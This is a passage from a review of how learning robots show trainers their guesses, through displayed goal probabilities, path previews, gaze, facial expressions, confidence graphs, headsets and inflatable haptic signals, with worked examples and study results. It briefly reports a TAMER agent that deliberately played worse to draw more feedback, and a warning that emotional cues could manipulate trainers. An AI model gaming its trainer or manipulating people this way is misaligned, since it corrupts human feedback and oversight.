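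Suppose the display gives the fork 80% and the spoon 20%. The two lie so close together that a push of size 1 brings the gripper 1 unit closer to both. Under the ordinary rule, the cost is −1 + 1 = 0 for either goal, and the push teaches the robot nothing. Under the new rule, it is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 for the fork and −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for the spoon. With β set to 1, the fork falls to

0.8e^0.2 / (0.8e^0.2 + 0.2e^0.8) ≈ 69%.

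Someone who wanted the fork would probably have stopped pushing, so continuing to push is evidence that the person wants the spoon. More pushes of this kind can lower the fork's probability towards 50%, but no further. The spoon becomes more likely than the fork only if the person steers in a direction that distinguishes the two.

In a third study, 12 people used the arm to fetch seasoning, a drink and cutlery. They gave fewer commands when the display was combined with the new rule than when it was combined with the old rule or when there was no display. They also rated the new combination as easier to control and better at predicting their goals. This suggests that showing the guess is more useful when the learning rule takes into account that the person has seen it. Ten of the 12 had interacted with robots before, and the arm was inferring the goal of the current task, which is easier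 than learning a lasting policy.

Similar reasoning could apply to button feedback. If Nexi announces a left turn and the trainer doesn't object, the silence is better evidence of approval than it would be without the announcement. TAMER, however, learns nothing from silence in either case.

### Previewing a path before correcting it

Nexi had only five actions to announce, but a robot arm can move in countless ways. *MILE* (2025) argues that showing people a robot's next action before the robot takes it is difficult and time-consuming. Its model of interventions therefore assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. If they expect the wrong action, they may intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when they should.

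People who watch a robot often intervene late. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress had stalled. By the software's estimate, their corrections were better than the robot's own actions in only about 52% to 70% of cases.

One way to show a robot's next action is to draw its future path. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed five students where a simulated car would go over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. The students took over when the path looked unsafe. After 10,000 training steps, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods.

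The display may explain little of the car's success. Cai and colleagues also used each intervention to teach the car what to prefer at several predicted positions farther along the path. In a separate test, a program replaced the students and used the same forecasts to decide when to intervene. Without this extra training, success fell from 81% to 42%, so the learning rule matters. Cai and colleagues did not measure how much seeing the path helped the students.

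Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested previews on a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. The software plans 1.5 seconds of movement and replans every half second, while a headset shows the operator the gripper's planned path in the workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over. The software keeps planning and showing new paths, and the operator hands back control when one looks acceptable. The system then pairs each rejected plan with the movement the arm actually made from the same position.

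The researchers trained the arm on these corrections in two ways. One method copied the corrective movements, and the other also learned to prefer them to the rejected plans. They tested each method with and without previews. The table gives success rates over 25 trials per task.

| Training method and corrections | Picking up a banana | Folding a towel | Cooking a carrot | Putting a lemon in a drawer | Average |
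|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, no preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Copying, with preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Preferences, no preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preferences, with preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |

Previews made little difference on average when the arm only copied the corrections, but a large difference when it also learned from the rejected plans. A mix of two previewed episodes and three ordinary ones complicates this result, because copying averaged 52% while the preference method, which also learns from rejected plans, fell to 12%. Each condition used only five episodes of correction, so another set might give different averages.

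Previews had a clearer effect on how the arm moved. When people correct a robot after a mistake, the data include the movements needed to recover, and the robot may copy these even when nothing has gone wrong. Over 120 successful attempts, arms trained on ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for arms trained on corrections made with a preview. The operators without a preview also wore no headset, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the drawn path from that of the headset.

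## Do gaze, gestures and facial expressions help the trainer?

A drawn path shows the trainer exactly where a gripper will go, but the trainer has to wear a headset to see it. A robot with a head can give a rougher preview by looking at an object before reaching for it, and a robot with a face can also react to what happens through its expression. People read such cues from one another without training, so several teams have built them into robots that learn. So far, experiments give stronger evidence that gaze helps the trainer than that emotional expressions do.

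### Looking before acting

Thomaz and colleagues added gaze to a later version of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game whose first players had tried to steer Sophie with rewards. The new version had a separate signal for guidance: players could click on an object to suggest that Sophie use it next. At every step, the software did the following:

1. It found the actions whose Q-values were highest in the current state, within a fixed margin β.
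2. It turned Sophie to look for one second at the object of each of these actions.
3. If the player had clicked on an object, it chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose at random among all actions, favouring those with higher values.
4. It carried out the action, paused briefly for a reward, and updated the Q-value.

Suppose the margin is 0.1, and the values are 0.50 for picking up the flour, 0.46 for the eggs, 0.43 for the bowl and 0.10 for the tray. Sophie looks at the flour, the eggs and the bowl, which takes three seconds. If the value for the flour later rises to 0.80, she looks only at the flour and then acts. Looking at more objects signals more uncertainty, and the objects she looks at show which actions she is choosing between.

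The gaze shows how close the actions' values are, not how much Sophie still has to learn. If the flour and eggs can go into the bowl in either order, a fully trained Sophie may still look at both. Sophie also looks at only one object, without checking the alternatives, when the value of that action is mistakenly high.

More than 75 people played the game online. Thomaz and colleagues compared players who had guidance and gaze with players who had guidance alone. They called uncertainty low when Sophie had three or fewer near-equal choices out of at most five, and high when she had three or more.

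| Share of players' guidance | With gaze | Without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| When uncertainty was low | 79% | 85% |
| When uncertainty was high | 48% | 36% |

The categories both include three choices, so each column adds up to more than 100%. Subtracting the overlap shows that, with gaze, the share of guidance that players gave when Sophie had only one or two choices fell from 64% to 52%, and the share given when she had four or five rose from 15% to 21%.

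Both differences in the table were significant in one-tailed tests (p = 0.015 and 0.027), which test for a change only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double these values, and the increase under high uncertainty would just miss the usual 5% threshold. Without gaze, Sophie waited the same time at every step, but with gaze she waited longer when she had more objects to look at. Some of the extra guidance may therefore have come from trainers having more time to click. The comparison covered the timing of guidance, so it doesn't show whether gaze made Sophie learn faster.

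### How Leonardo's gaze exposed errors

Thomaz and colleagues also tested nonverbal cues on the physical robot Leonardo, whose face has more than 20 motors. Twenty-one people taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, checked that it knew them, and had it turn them all on. They taught by speaking and pointing, without giving rewards. Sometimes the vision software missed a pointing gesture or the speech software misrecognised a phrase, so Leonardo could attach a name to the wrong button.

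For half the participants, Leonardo's eyes followed their faces and pointing. It shrugged and looked puzzled when the software failed to understand a phrase or received a name without a pointing gesture. For the others, it looked straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing to a button, and it showed what it knew only when they asked. The researchers discarded three sessions, two because the robot malfunctioned, which left nine people in each group.

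| Measure | With cues | Without cues | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, all sessions | 105 s | 176 s | 0.082 |
| Whole task, two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s | 0.008 |
| Naming the buttons, all sessions | 57 s | 125 s | 0.086 |
| Naming the buttons, two or more errors | 65 s | 250 s | 0.003 |
| Requests to point to a named button | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.015 |

The videos suggest how the cues helped. If someone wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo staring at the red one, they quickly pointed to the red button and named that instead. People also kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and lowered their hand when it looked back at them. Without these cues, they often pointed too briefly for the vision software and discovered the error only when Leonardo pressed the wrong button. By then it was hard to tell which step had gone wrong.

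The cues saved no time in sessions with at most one error. The whole task took 90 seconds with cues and 82 without, and naming the buttons took 41 seconds with cues and 25 without. The time spent waiting for a robot to look is worthwhile only if the look sometimes reveals a mistake.

The large difference in sessions with two or more errors comes from very few people, since the reported averages imply only six such sessions with cues and four without. The researchers also sorted the sessions by number of errors, which the cues may have affected. The drop in requests to check Leonardo's knowledge is firmer evidence because it is based on all participants. But Leonardo gazed, shrugged, nodded and blinked in the same sessions, so the study cannot separate the effect of gaze from that of the other cues.

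Ordinary gaze shows only a direction. To make it more specific, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, in *Mirror Eyes* (2025), gave a robot screen eyes that display a mirror image of whatever the robot is attending to. Thirty-three people told the robot to pick up and place objects, watched it work, and interrupted it when it made a mistake. Nobody explained the eyes to them. With the mirror images, they noticed wrong actions earlier and felt more aware of how the robot was processing information than with plain eyes. However, they only supervised the robot and did not train it. For the arm that clears the table, such eyes could show that the camera is pointed at the glass, but not that the software has classed the glass as empty.

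### When people misread the robot's gaze

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a robot used gaze to show what it had learned. People demonstrated how to sort objects into three bins. Each time the teacher picked up an object, the robot looked at the bin where it expected the object to go, and then learned from where the teacher put it.

The software assigns a probability to each possible sorting rule. Suppose it gives 80% to "nearest bin" and 20% to "bin of the same shape", and each rule predicts its own bin with 90% probability and each of the other two with 5%. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3. The predictions are

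P(bin 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

P(bin 3) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22.

The robot looks at bin 1, turning its head at 73% of full speed because slower movement is meant to signal lower confidence. When the teacher puts the object in bin 3, the probability of the shape rule rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%. A teacher who understood the look knows that the robot was using the wrong rule, and can choose the next object to test whether it still uses that rule.

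Huang and colleagues first tried the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner, which moved to its chosen bin and announced its guess. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The effect of the guesses depended on what the learner was like:

- One learner started with a strong preference for the nearest bin. When people could see its guesses, they demonstrated more objects from the outer ring, and it became more accurate.
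- Another had no initial preference. Its accuracy did not change, but people judged its knowledge better.
- A third had software that could not represent shape. People persisted with the outer ring until they realised that the learner would never get it. Its accuracy fell, but they ended up with a better idea of what it could do.

The researchers then moved the task to a PR2, a physical robot that could signal only by turning its head, and did not tell the 17 students who taught it what the gaze meant. Nine worked out that the gaze was related to the robot's idea of the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding to show it had understood. When the robot used gaze, the nine demonstrated more outer-ring objects and their robot learned the task better. Gaze had neither effect for the other eight. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at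 different speeds.

All 17 participants taught the robot without gaze first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The eight who misread the gaze had the same practice and did not improve, which counts against that explanation, but the other nine may have been more attentive teachers to begin with. The obvious remedy for misreading is to tell people what the gaze means, which Huang and colleagues suggest for future work.

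A misreading like this could do more damage when the teacher gives rewards. A teacher who mistakes the robot's glance at the wrong bin for a nod may conclude that the robot has finished learning and stop giving feedback.

People can read meaning into a robot's speed when asked to judge it. *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* describes an online study in which 167 people watched a robot practise a task and imagined that they had taught it. The robot's gaze, arm speed and pauses changed how confident and how eager to learn it seemed. An engineer who slows an arm down to protect glasses may therefore unintentionally make the robot look unsure.

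### Asking for help and showing an interest

A cue can be useful even if the person doesn't know exactly what it means, as long as the right response is obvious. Thomaz and Cakmak, in *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (2009), studied this with Junior, a 10-inch humanoid torso with a webcam for a head. Junior learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects, which people placed in front of it one at a time. It could act only when the object was in the centre of its view. With half of the 14 participants, Junior responded to an object placed too far to one side by tilting its head up, as if looking at the person, and back down. With the other half, it stayed still.

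Everyone in the gaze group noticed the look and moved the object in response. Afterwards, none of them could say precisely what the problem had been. They thought Junior could not see the object or was confused. In the group without gaze, people kept waiting for Junior to act, and two had to ask the experimenter for help.

The measured benefit was less clear. After an error, people took an average of 11.69 seconds longer than usual with gaze and 13.57 seconds longer without it, a difference that was not significant. When Thomaz and Cakmak removed one unusual participant, the average with gaze fell to 5.93 seconds and the difference became significant. Judging from the test statistics, this participant accounted for 23 of the 97 errors in the analysis. With so few people, the result depends heavily on whether that participant is included.

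Gaze can also influence what people teach. In *Why Robots Should Be Social*, de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015) had 38 people teach animal categories to LightHead, a robot with an animated face projected onto a mask. In each of 50 rounds, a screen showed three animals. The teacher chose one and named its category, such as "mammal", and the robot guessed which animal the teacher meant. For half of the teachers, before they chose, LightHead looked at the animal least like those it knew and said something like "I would like to learn this one."

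Teachers chose the robot's preferred animal 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The robot guessed correctly in 62.6% of rounds when it showed a preference and 56.6% when it did not (p = 0.033). But teachers who followed its preference more often did not clearly get better results (correlation 0.09). The share of correct guesses may also depend on which animals teachers chose, because it counted guesses about those animals rather than a fixed test set. Teachers whose robot expressed a preference chose more fish and insects and fewer mammals.

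With women as teachers, the robot did significantly better when it showed a preference, but with men it did not. Each group had only about ten people, so the result needs replicating. LightHead also always combined its gaze with speech, so its words may account for most of the benefit.

### Turning a learning signal into an emotion

Gaze can show where a robot's attention is and what it may do next, but not whether it is making progress. A robot that is trying out new actions may look the same as one that has settled on a bad policy, though the trainer should correct only the second. *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) proposes that robots show the difference by expressing emotions calculated from their own learning.

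The calculation uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the software expected from an action and the value it received. In Q-learning this is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A positive error appears as joy and a negative one as distress. If the software can simulate future steps, an error it anticipates appears as hope or fear. Broekens and Chetouani use these words as labels for parts of the calculation, and say that they should not be taken literally.

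Suppose the table-clearing arm values gripping a glass at 2, with γ set to 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple. It grips the glass, the trainer presses +1, and the best next action is worth 4. The error is

δ = 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = +1,

so the robot smiles. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of gripping rises to 2.5. If the same thing happens again, the error is 0.5, and the time after that it is 0.25. The smile fades as success becomes routine. If the glass slips instead, the trainer presses −1 and nothing of value lies ahead, the error is −1 + 0 − 2 = −3, and the robot shows distress.

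The robot's expression does not always match the trainer's feedback. If the trainer presses −1 but the next state turns out to be worth 8, the error is −1 + 4 − 2 = +1, and the robot smiles after negative feedback. With TAMER, the robot could look distressed after praise. TAMER's error is the human reward minus the predicted reward, so a single +1 can fall short of the prediction and make the error negative, as it did when MacGlashan and colleagues praised their robot for staying still. A distressed expression would reflect that error accurately but would baffle most trainers.

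Broekens and Chetouani illustrate their proposal with a new household robot that wanders around a bedroom. Its owner thinks it is lost and guides it back to the living room. If the robot looked happy while it wandered, the owner might realise it was learning about the room. If it showed distress when the owner pushed it away, then fear as the pushing continued, the owner might let it carry on.

Continued distress might be clearer if the robot expressed it as frustration, and nobody knows how strongly or for how long a robot should express an error. Thomaz and colleagues had already run into this problem with the robot Leonardo. When its face continuously showed an average of its internal state, it looked almost neutral, so they had it hold a full expression for two or three seconds instead. On a robot like Nexi, which took a new action every 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, an expression that long could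 last into the next action and seem to be a response to it.

### Do emotional robots get better teaching?

Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tested the proposal on iCub, a humanoid learning to point at balls in a particular order. Twenty-three people used a joystick to give it continuous feedback from −100 to +100. In one session, iCub only pointed. In the other, its face reacted to the temporal-difference error, and it looked at a ball before pointing to it. When it was unsure, it first moved its hand in mid-air as if thinking.

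People typically began giving feedback to the mechanical robot halfway through its pointing movement, but to the expressive robot while it was still looking at the ball. They also rated the expressive robot as more likeable and better able to feel joy. These ratings show that people noticed the expressions, but not that they understood the learning process. The study reports no comparison of how well the robot learned.

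Earlier feedback is useful only if the software credits it to the upcoming action. Nexi's credit rule would assign a press made during the look to what the robot was doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before, which might still be the previous action. A robot that looks before it acts therefore needs a credit rule that treats the look as the start of the action. In a fuller account, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and Rea report a reliable time window for collecting the feedback.

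They also found that movement revealed the robot's state better than facial expressions did, and that gaze worked well for showing what it intended to do next. Hesitation worked less well because people sometimes mistook the uncertain hand movement for a separate action. In the 2020 results, people gave negative feedback during this movement, and the feedback was slightly negative even when iCub then chose the right ball. A robot could therefore be punished for showing uncertainty before a correct action.

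A larger experiment found no benefit for teaching. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, had 61 people teach a small humanoid, NAO, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. One version of NAO showed no emotion. Another expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases whenever the calculated error exceeded 0.2 in either direction. A third also named the colour it was expressing hope or fear about. The versions did not differ significantly in how people taught or how fast the robot learned. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only clear difference was that people found the version that expressed emotions without naming colours more novel than the unemotional one.

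With about 20 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens give good reasons to think that the emotions could have had little effect in this task. People could easily keep track of which colours NAO knew. They also chose every colour themselves, so they never had to stop the robot from doing something. And they could not tell from the emotions what to do differently. If NAO was afraid of green, for example, it was unclear whether to avoid green or practise it. The researchers recommend testing emotions on a harder task in which the robot acts partly by itself and the person can intervene.

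Smaller studies have not settled the question either. In *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction* (2021), 28 people rated a robot's colours, icons and gestures online, and Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens describe the result for transparency as inconclusive. They say a later study by some of the same researchers found a slight increase in transparency. In that line of work, *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Emotional Expressions* links the robot's emotions to its learning progress and its certainty about its next action.

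### Does an expression show what the robot learned?

The latest version of the idea aims only to show that the robot is learning. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, reanalysed what people had written about learning robots in Hilpert and colleagues' earlier studies. Observers often took exploration or repeated failure as a sign that a robot was not learning at all. The proposed signal, called Insight, is the average size of the last N temporal-difference errors, ignoring their signs:

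Insight = (1/N) Σ |δ|.

If the last five errors are 0, +1, 0, −1 and 0, their plain average is 0, but Insight is 2/5 = 0.4. Results that are better than expected and results that are worse both count, because the software learns from both.

In a simulation, a cleaning robot earned rewards for removing dirt and reaching the exit, and penalties for breaking vases. Insight peaked sharply before the robot's rewards visibly rose, so a trainer who saw the peaks would know that the apparently aimless robot was learning. After the robot's behaviour had stopped changing, the peak moved back along the route from the exit towards the start as the software updated the value of earlier steps. Insight then faded almost everywhere except near the vases, which the robot visited too rarely to learn to expect the penalty.

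No trainer has yet used the signal. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens leave open how a robot should express it and whether people would understand it. They also warn that emotional cues could make a robot seem more capable than it is, or manipulate people into giving more feedback. That risk matters especially for human reward, because trainers already tend to favour praise, and a robot that looks hurt could make them more reluctant to press −1.

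Insight shows how much the software's predictions are changing, not what it has learned, and a large prediction error doesn't always mean progress. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 at random with equal probability and has no later consequences. The correct value is 0, but even a robot that predicts exactly 0 will have an error of size 1 every time. Insight would stay high although the robot had nothing left to learn. An inconsistent trainer could have the same effect.

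Gaze or speech can supply some of the missing content. A robot that looks at a wine glass while it seems surprised shows which object the surprise is about, and NAO's third version named the colour. Neither shows the trainer whether the arm has learned to grip glasses lower or to avoid them. The trainer has to watch what the arm does with the next glass to find out.

An expression of this kind cannot reveal that the software is learning from a false state, because the software calculates the expression from that same state. If Nexi had been able to show distress, it would have done so at each misplaced −1 after the artifact left the cameras' range, and the trainer would have thought that Nexi had learned the intended lesson. Gaze would have been more useful here, because if Nexi had kept turning its head towards the artifact's recorded position, the trainer could have seen that it was looking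 at empty floor.

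## Do screens, augmented reality and touch signals help the trainer?

A robot's gaze and facial expressions convey little detail, and people often misread them. A graph on a screen, a marker in a headset or a squeeze on the wrist can convey more exact information, such as how confident the software is about its next move. But an early experiment with TAMER suggests that an exact signal can also draw the trainer's attention to the wrong goal.

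### Graphs of confidence and past performance

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet. The agents were simulated, so there were no lagging motors or lost objects, and trainers could slow the game down or pause it. Sixteen people used the ordinary interface. Another 19 also saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move, and 16 saw a graph of how many lines it had cleared in each game. Everyone could train as often as they liked for a week.

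| Graph | Feedback, compared with no graph | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 390% more | 645 |
| Past performance | 165% more | 1,242 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback people gave, but neither difference in lines cleared was significant (one-tailed p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph and 0.27 for the performance graph). Li and colleagues credit the performance graph with better play in their summary, but the experiment does not establish that either graph changed how well the agents played.

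The uncertainty graph may have hurt because of how the software calculated uncertainty. It used the formula

U(s) = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current state to the three most similar states in which the trainer has already given feedback. Suppose these distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the trainer now presses a button, the current state joins the list at a distance of 0, the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 6. Both +1 and −1 shrink the bar by the same amount, and so does a press made at random.

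In a longer account, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested whether careless presses could explain the lower scores. They took the records of trainers who had seen no graph, added random feedback to some of the moves that had received none, and trained new agents on the altered records. When they added feedback to 25% of these moves, the new agents' scores and average uncertainty were about the same as those of agents from the uncertainty group. Adding feedback to 50% matched the uncertainty better for the later part of training. These results fit the idea that trainers sometimes pressed a button just to shrink the bar, and did so more often once the agent had stopped improving, but they don't prove it.

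The real trainers' feedback is consistent with this. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider variety of boards than the others did, and within that group, those who focused on a narrower range of boards had better agents. An earlier TAMER agent deliberately played worse whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. This got it more feedback, but it also ended up performing worse than an ordinary agent.

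Li and colleagues relate their results to the management maxim "you get what you measure". If so, trainers should see a measure of what they actually want, such as lines cleared in Tetris. That is harder with a physical robot, because a Tetris program can count lines, but an arm that clears a table would need some way to detect that a glass had reached the sink unbroken. A robot that could detect this reliably could also learn from it directly, and would need a trainer less.

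### Turning disagreement into a marker or a squeeze

In an experiment in Habibian and colleagues' 2023 review, twelve people taught a physical seven-joint arm to assemble a simple chair by fitting wooden legs into a base. The researchers had already trained the arm on a few correct examples, but not enough for it to do the whole task. When the arm went wrong, the person could stop it and move it by hand to the correct waypoint, a position it should pass through. The software added this correction to its data and retrained the arm.

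Each person taught the arm in three conditions:

- With no added signal, they could only watch how the arm moved.
- With a monitor, they also saw a simulated copy of the arm, with a sphere at each waypoint it had learned. Green meant that the software was confident about the waypoint and red that it was not.
- With a headset and wristband, they saw the waypoints drawn in the real workspace. The wristband inflated and squeezed their wrist when the arm came close to a waypoint about which the software was unsure.

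To measure confidence, the software trained several policies on the same data, each with different random starting values. The policies produced similar waypoints where the data clearly determined the right action, but their waypoints could differ where the data were sparse. The software used the average as the arm's next waypoint and classed the arm as unsure if the standard deviation exceeded 0.45.

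Suppose there are four policies, and consider the angle they propose for a single joint:

| Proposed angles | Average | Standard deviation | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | Green marker, or no squeeze |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Red marker, or a squeeze |

The waypoint is the same in both rows, so the trainer could not tell from its position alone that anything was wrong. In the second row, none of the four policies proposed the average angle. A red marker can therefore represent a compromise between two quite different plans.

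A green marker shows that the policies agree, but they may all be wrong. If the person repeatedly guides a chair leg to the wrong hole, all four policies will learn the wrong hole and the marker will turn green. A perception error has the same effect, because every policy receives the same false state.

### What the chair experiment found

In 35% of trials without added signals, people misread what the arm was trying to do. In one case, the arm was reaching for the left-most chair leg, and the person "corrected" it by moving it to the right-most one. With either the monitor or the headset and wristband, people always corrected the subtask the arm was attempting.

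The arm also learned more accurately. Habibian and colleagues measured how far the gripper ended up from the actual positions of the chair parts. This error was significantly lower with the monitor than without added signals, and significantly lower still with the headset and wristband.

People's opinions did not follow the same order. They trusted the arm significantly more with the monitor than without added signals, and thought it learned better. The headset and wristband also scored higher than no signal on both questions, but not significantly. People preferred either display to none, and on average they liked the monitor best. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, and one complained that the monitor made them look away from the robot.

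The experiment gives good evidence that people misjudge a learning robot's intentions and that showing its waypoints can prevent this. It did not test human reward, because participants corrected the arm by hand instead of giving approval or disapproval. The same misunderstanding can also lead to wrong rewards. A trainer who thinks the arm is reaching badly for the right-hand leg, when it is reaching well for the left-hand one, will press −1 and punish a good movement. Markers should prevent some of these mistakes, but how many is unknown.

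It is also unclear whether the headset, the wristband or both lowered the error. The drawn waypoints were probably enough to stop people misreading the subtask, since showing them on a monitor did so without a wristband. The further drop in error could come from seeing the waypoints in their real positions, from the wristband's squeeze, or from both.

*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) tested a headset and a touch signal, separately and together, while people taught a robot and worked on a distracting second task. The headset showed what the robot had inferred, and the touch signal alerted people when the robot needed teaching. The combination worked better than either alone, and people preferred it. The touch signal seemed to reduce the time they spent monitoring the robot.

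A monitor that provided both the robot's inference and the alerts did roughly as well as the headset alone. The researchers therefore suggest that a monitor with a touch signal might do about as well as a headset with one. People also wouldn't have to wear a heavy headset, but the researchers didn't test this combination in either experiment.

### Feeling the robot's uncertainty while guiding it

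Someone who guides a robot arm by hand is already touching it. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022) describes soft plastic pouches, wrapped around the arm, that signal to the trainer through this contact. The pouches inflated in parts of the task where the software was unsure, with pressure rising from 1 psi (pounds per square inch) at 0% uncertainty to 3 psi at 100%.

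In a test with a stationary pipe, ten people could on average distinguish pressures that differed by 0.23 psi, or about 11 percentage points of uncertainty on the arm's scale. But people could squeeze the pouches for as long as they wanted, and in a repeat of the test they took an average of 25 seconds for each pair of pressures. Someone steering an arm has much less time and can probably feel only coarser differences.

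Another ten people taught an arm three tasks, such as picking up a ball and putting it in a basket. The researchers had trained the arm on expert demonstrations with the beginning or the end cut out, so they knew where it needed help. Each person first guided the arm through the whole task to find the part where it was uncertain, then demonstrated only that part. They did this with the pouches on the arm, with the same pouches on the table, and with a monitor that showed uncertainty as a percentage.

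With the pouches on the arm, people spent less time on the second demonstration, and that demonstration reduced the software's uncertainty more than with either alternative. They were not significantly better at finding the uncertain part than with the monitor (p = 0.287). One explanation, given in the first report of this experiment, *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), is that people who used the monitor often paused to read it, and the pauses became part of the demonstration the arm learned from.

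A display can also conflict with what people already believe about robots. Some participants apparently expected the arm to know the start of every task, and one asked how a robot could be confused at the beginning. A trainer with this belief might dismiss a correct signal as a fault.

The reduction in uncertainty is limited evidence of learning, because the researchers did not report whether the arm then performed the tasks better. In Tetris, the trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback, but their agents had the lowest average score.

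A second experiment measured the quality of the demonstrations directly. Twelve people guided a robot arm through a mock welding task that required attention to the arm's height, angle and distance from the table's edge at different moments. The signals showed which of the three needed attention. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues compared a monitor with two arrangements of the pouches. In one, each part of the arm carried a different signal, so people had to move their hands to feel all three. In the other, people could feel all three signals wherever they held the arm.

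People finished faster with all three signals in one place than with the monitor, and their demonstrations improved by about the same amount. Their demonstrations improved significantly less when the signals were spread along the arm. Eight people preferred the signals in one place, four preferred the monitor, and nobody preferred the signals spread along the arm.

In a test on stationary pipes, people correctly identified the strongest of three signals 96% of the time when the signals were far apart and 93% of the time when they were together. A designer relying on this test would have placed the signals far apart. That would have been the wrong choice for teaching, because people had to let go of the arm to get the small gain in accuracy.

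### Does everyone need the same touch signal?

Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer*, built inflatable rings for the fingers that could vary in pressure, in how fast they pulsed, or in how much of the finger they pressed. The wearer could switch between these signals by reconnecting a few air tubes. An algorithm recommended a pair of signals for each person, based on how much information the pair should convey:

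I = H(s) − H(s | θ).

H(s) measures the variety of signals the display can produce. H(s | θ) measures how unsure the wearer is about which signal goes with a given message θ. Suppose a ring has four equally likely pressures, so H(s) is 2 bits. If the wearer can only narrow each message down to two of the pressures, H(s | θ) is 1 bit, and the ring conveys 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A ring with two pulse rates that the wearer never confuses also conveys 1 bit, so adding levels is useful only if the wearer can tell them apart.

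Thirteen people used the rings to find out where to guide a robot arm. The algorithm recommended pressure and area for nine of them, pressure and pulse rate for three, and area and pulse rate for one. The recommendation did not always match what people had said they liked. When the target was a square on a four-by-four grid, people made smaller errors with the recommended pair than with either other pair. When they had to choose one of seven ingredients and one of three plates, the recommended pair significantly outperformed only the pair ranked last.

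These results support fitting the signal to the person, but they are less certain than the reported p-values suggest. The tests treated the 104 trials in each condition as independent, although they came from only 13 people.

The rings also show how little information a touch signal can carry. With four pressures and three areas, they could produce at most 12 messages, fewer than the 16 squares in the grid. One participant found area "super hard" to use for choosing an ingredient. The messages were goals that the researchers had set for the arm, and a summary of what a robot has learned would usually be more complicated.

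### Showing what the robot's body can do

A person may also not know what movements a robot can make. This is a particular problem when people record demonstrations with a handheld gripper and no robot in the room, because they can easily move in ways the robot's arm cannot copy.

*RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) uses a headset to draw a virtual robot arm over the real table. As a person records a demonstration by moving a handheld gripper, the software calculates the joint angles the arm would need and draws the arm in that position. Five people with little experience of controlling robot arms each recorded ten demonstrations with the virtual arm and ten without it, giving 50 of each kind. The movements exceeded the arm's joint limits in 3 demonstrations with the virtual arm and 16 without it. They exceeded its speed limits in 11 with the virtual arm and 29 without it.

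In the headset condition, people could also line up the gripper with the virtual arm before each demonstration. This gave them a more consistent starting position, which may account for part of the improvement. People moved more slowly when they could see the virtual arm, apparently to let it catch up.

These were demonstrations, and the display showed fixed limits of the robot's body, not what it had learned. A similar display might still help a trainer who gives rewards. A trainer who doesn't know a plate is out of reach may keep punishing the table-clearing arm for leaving it there, even though nothing the arm can do would earn their approval.

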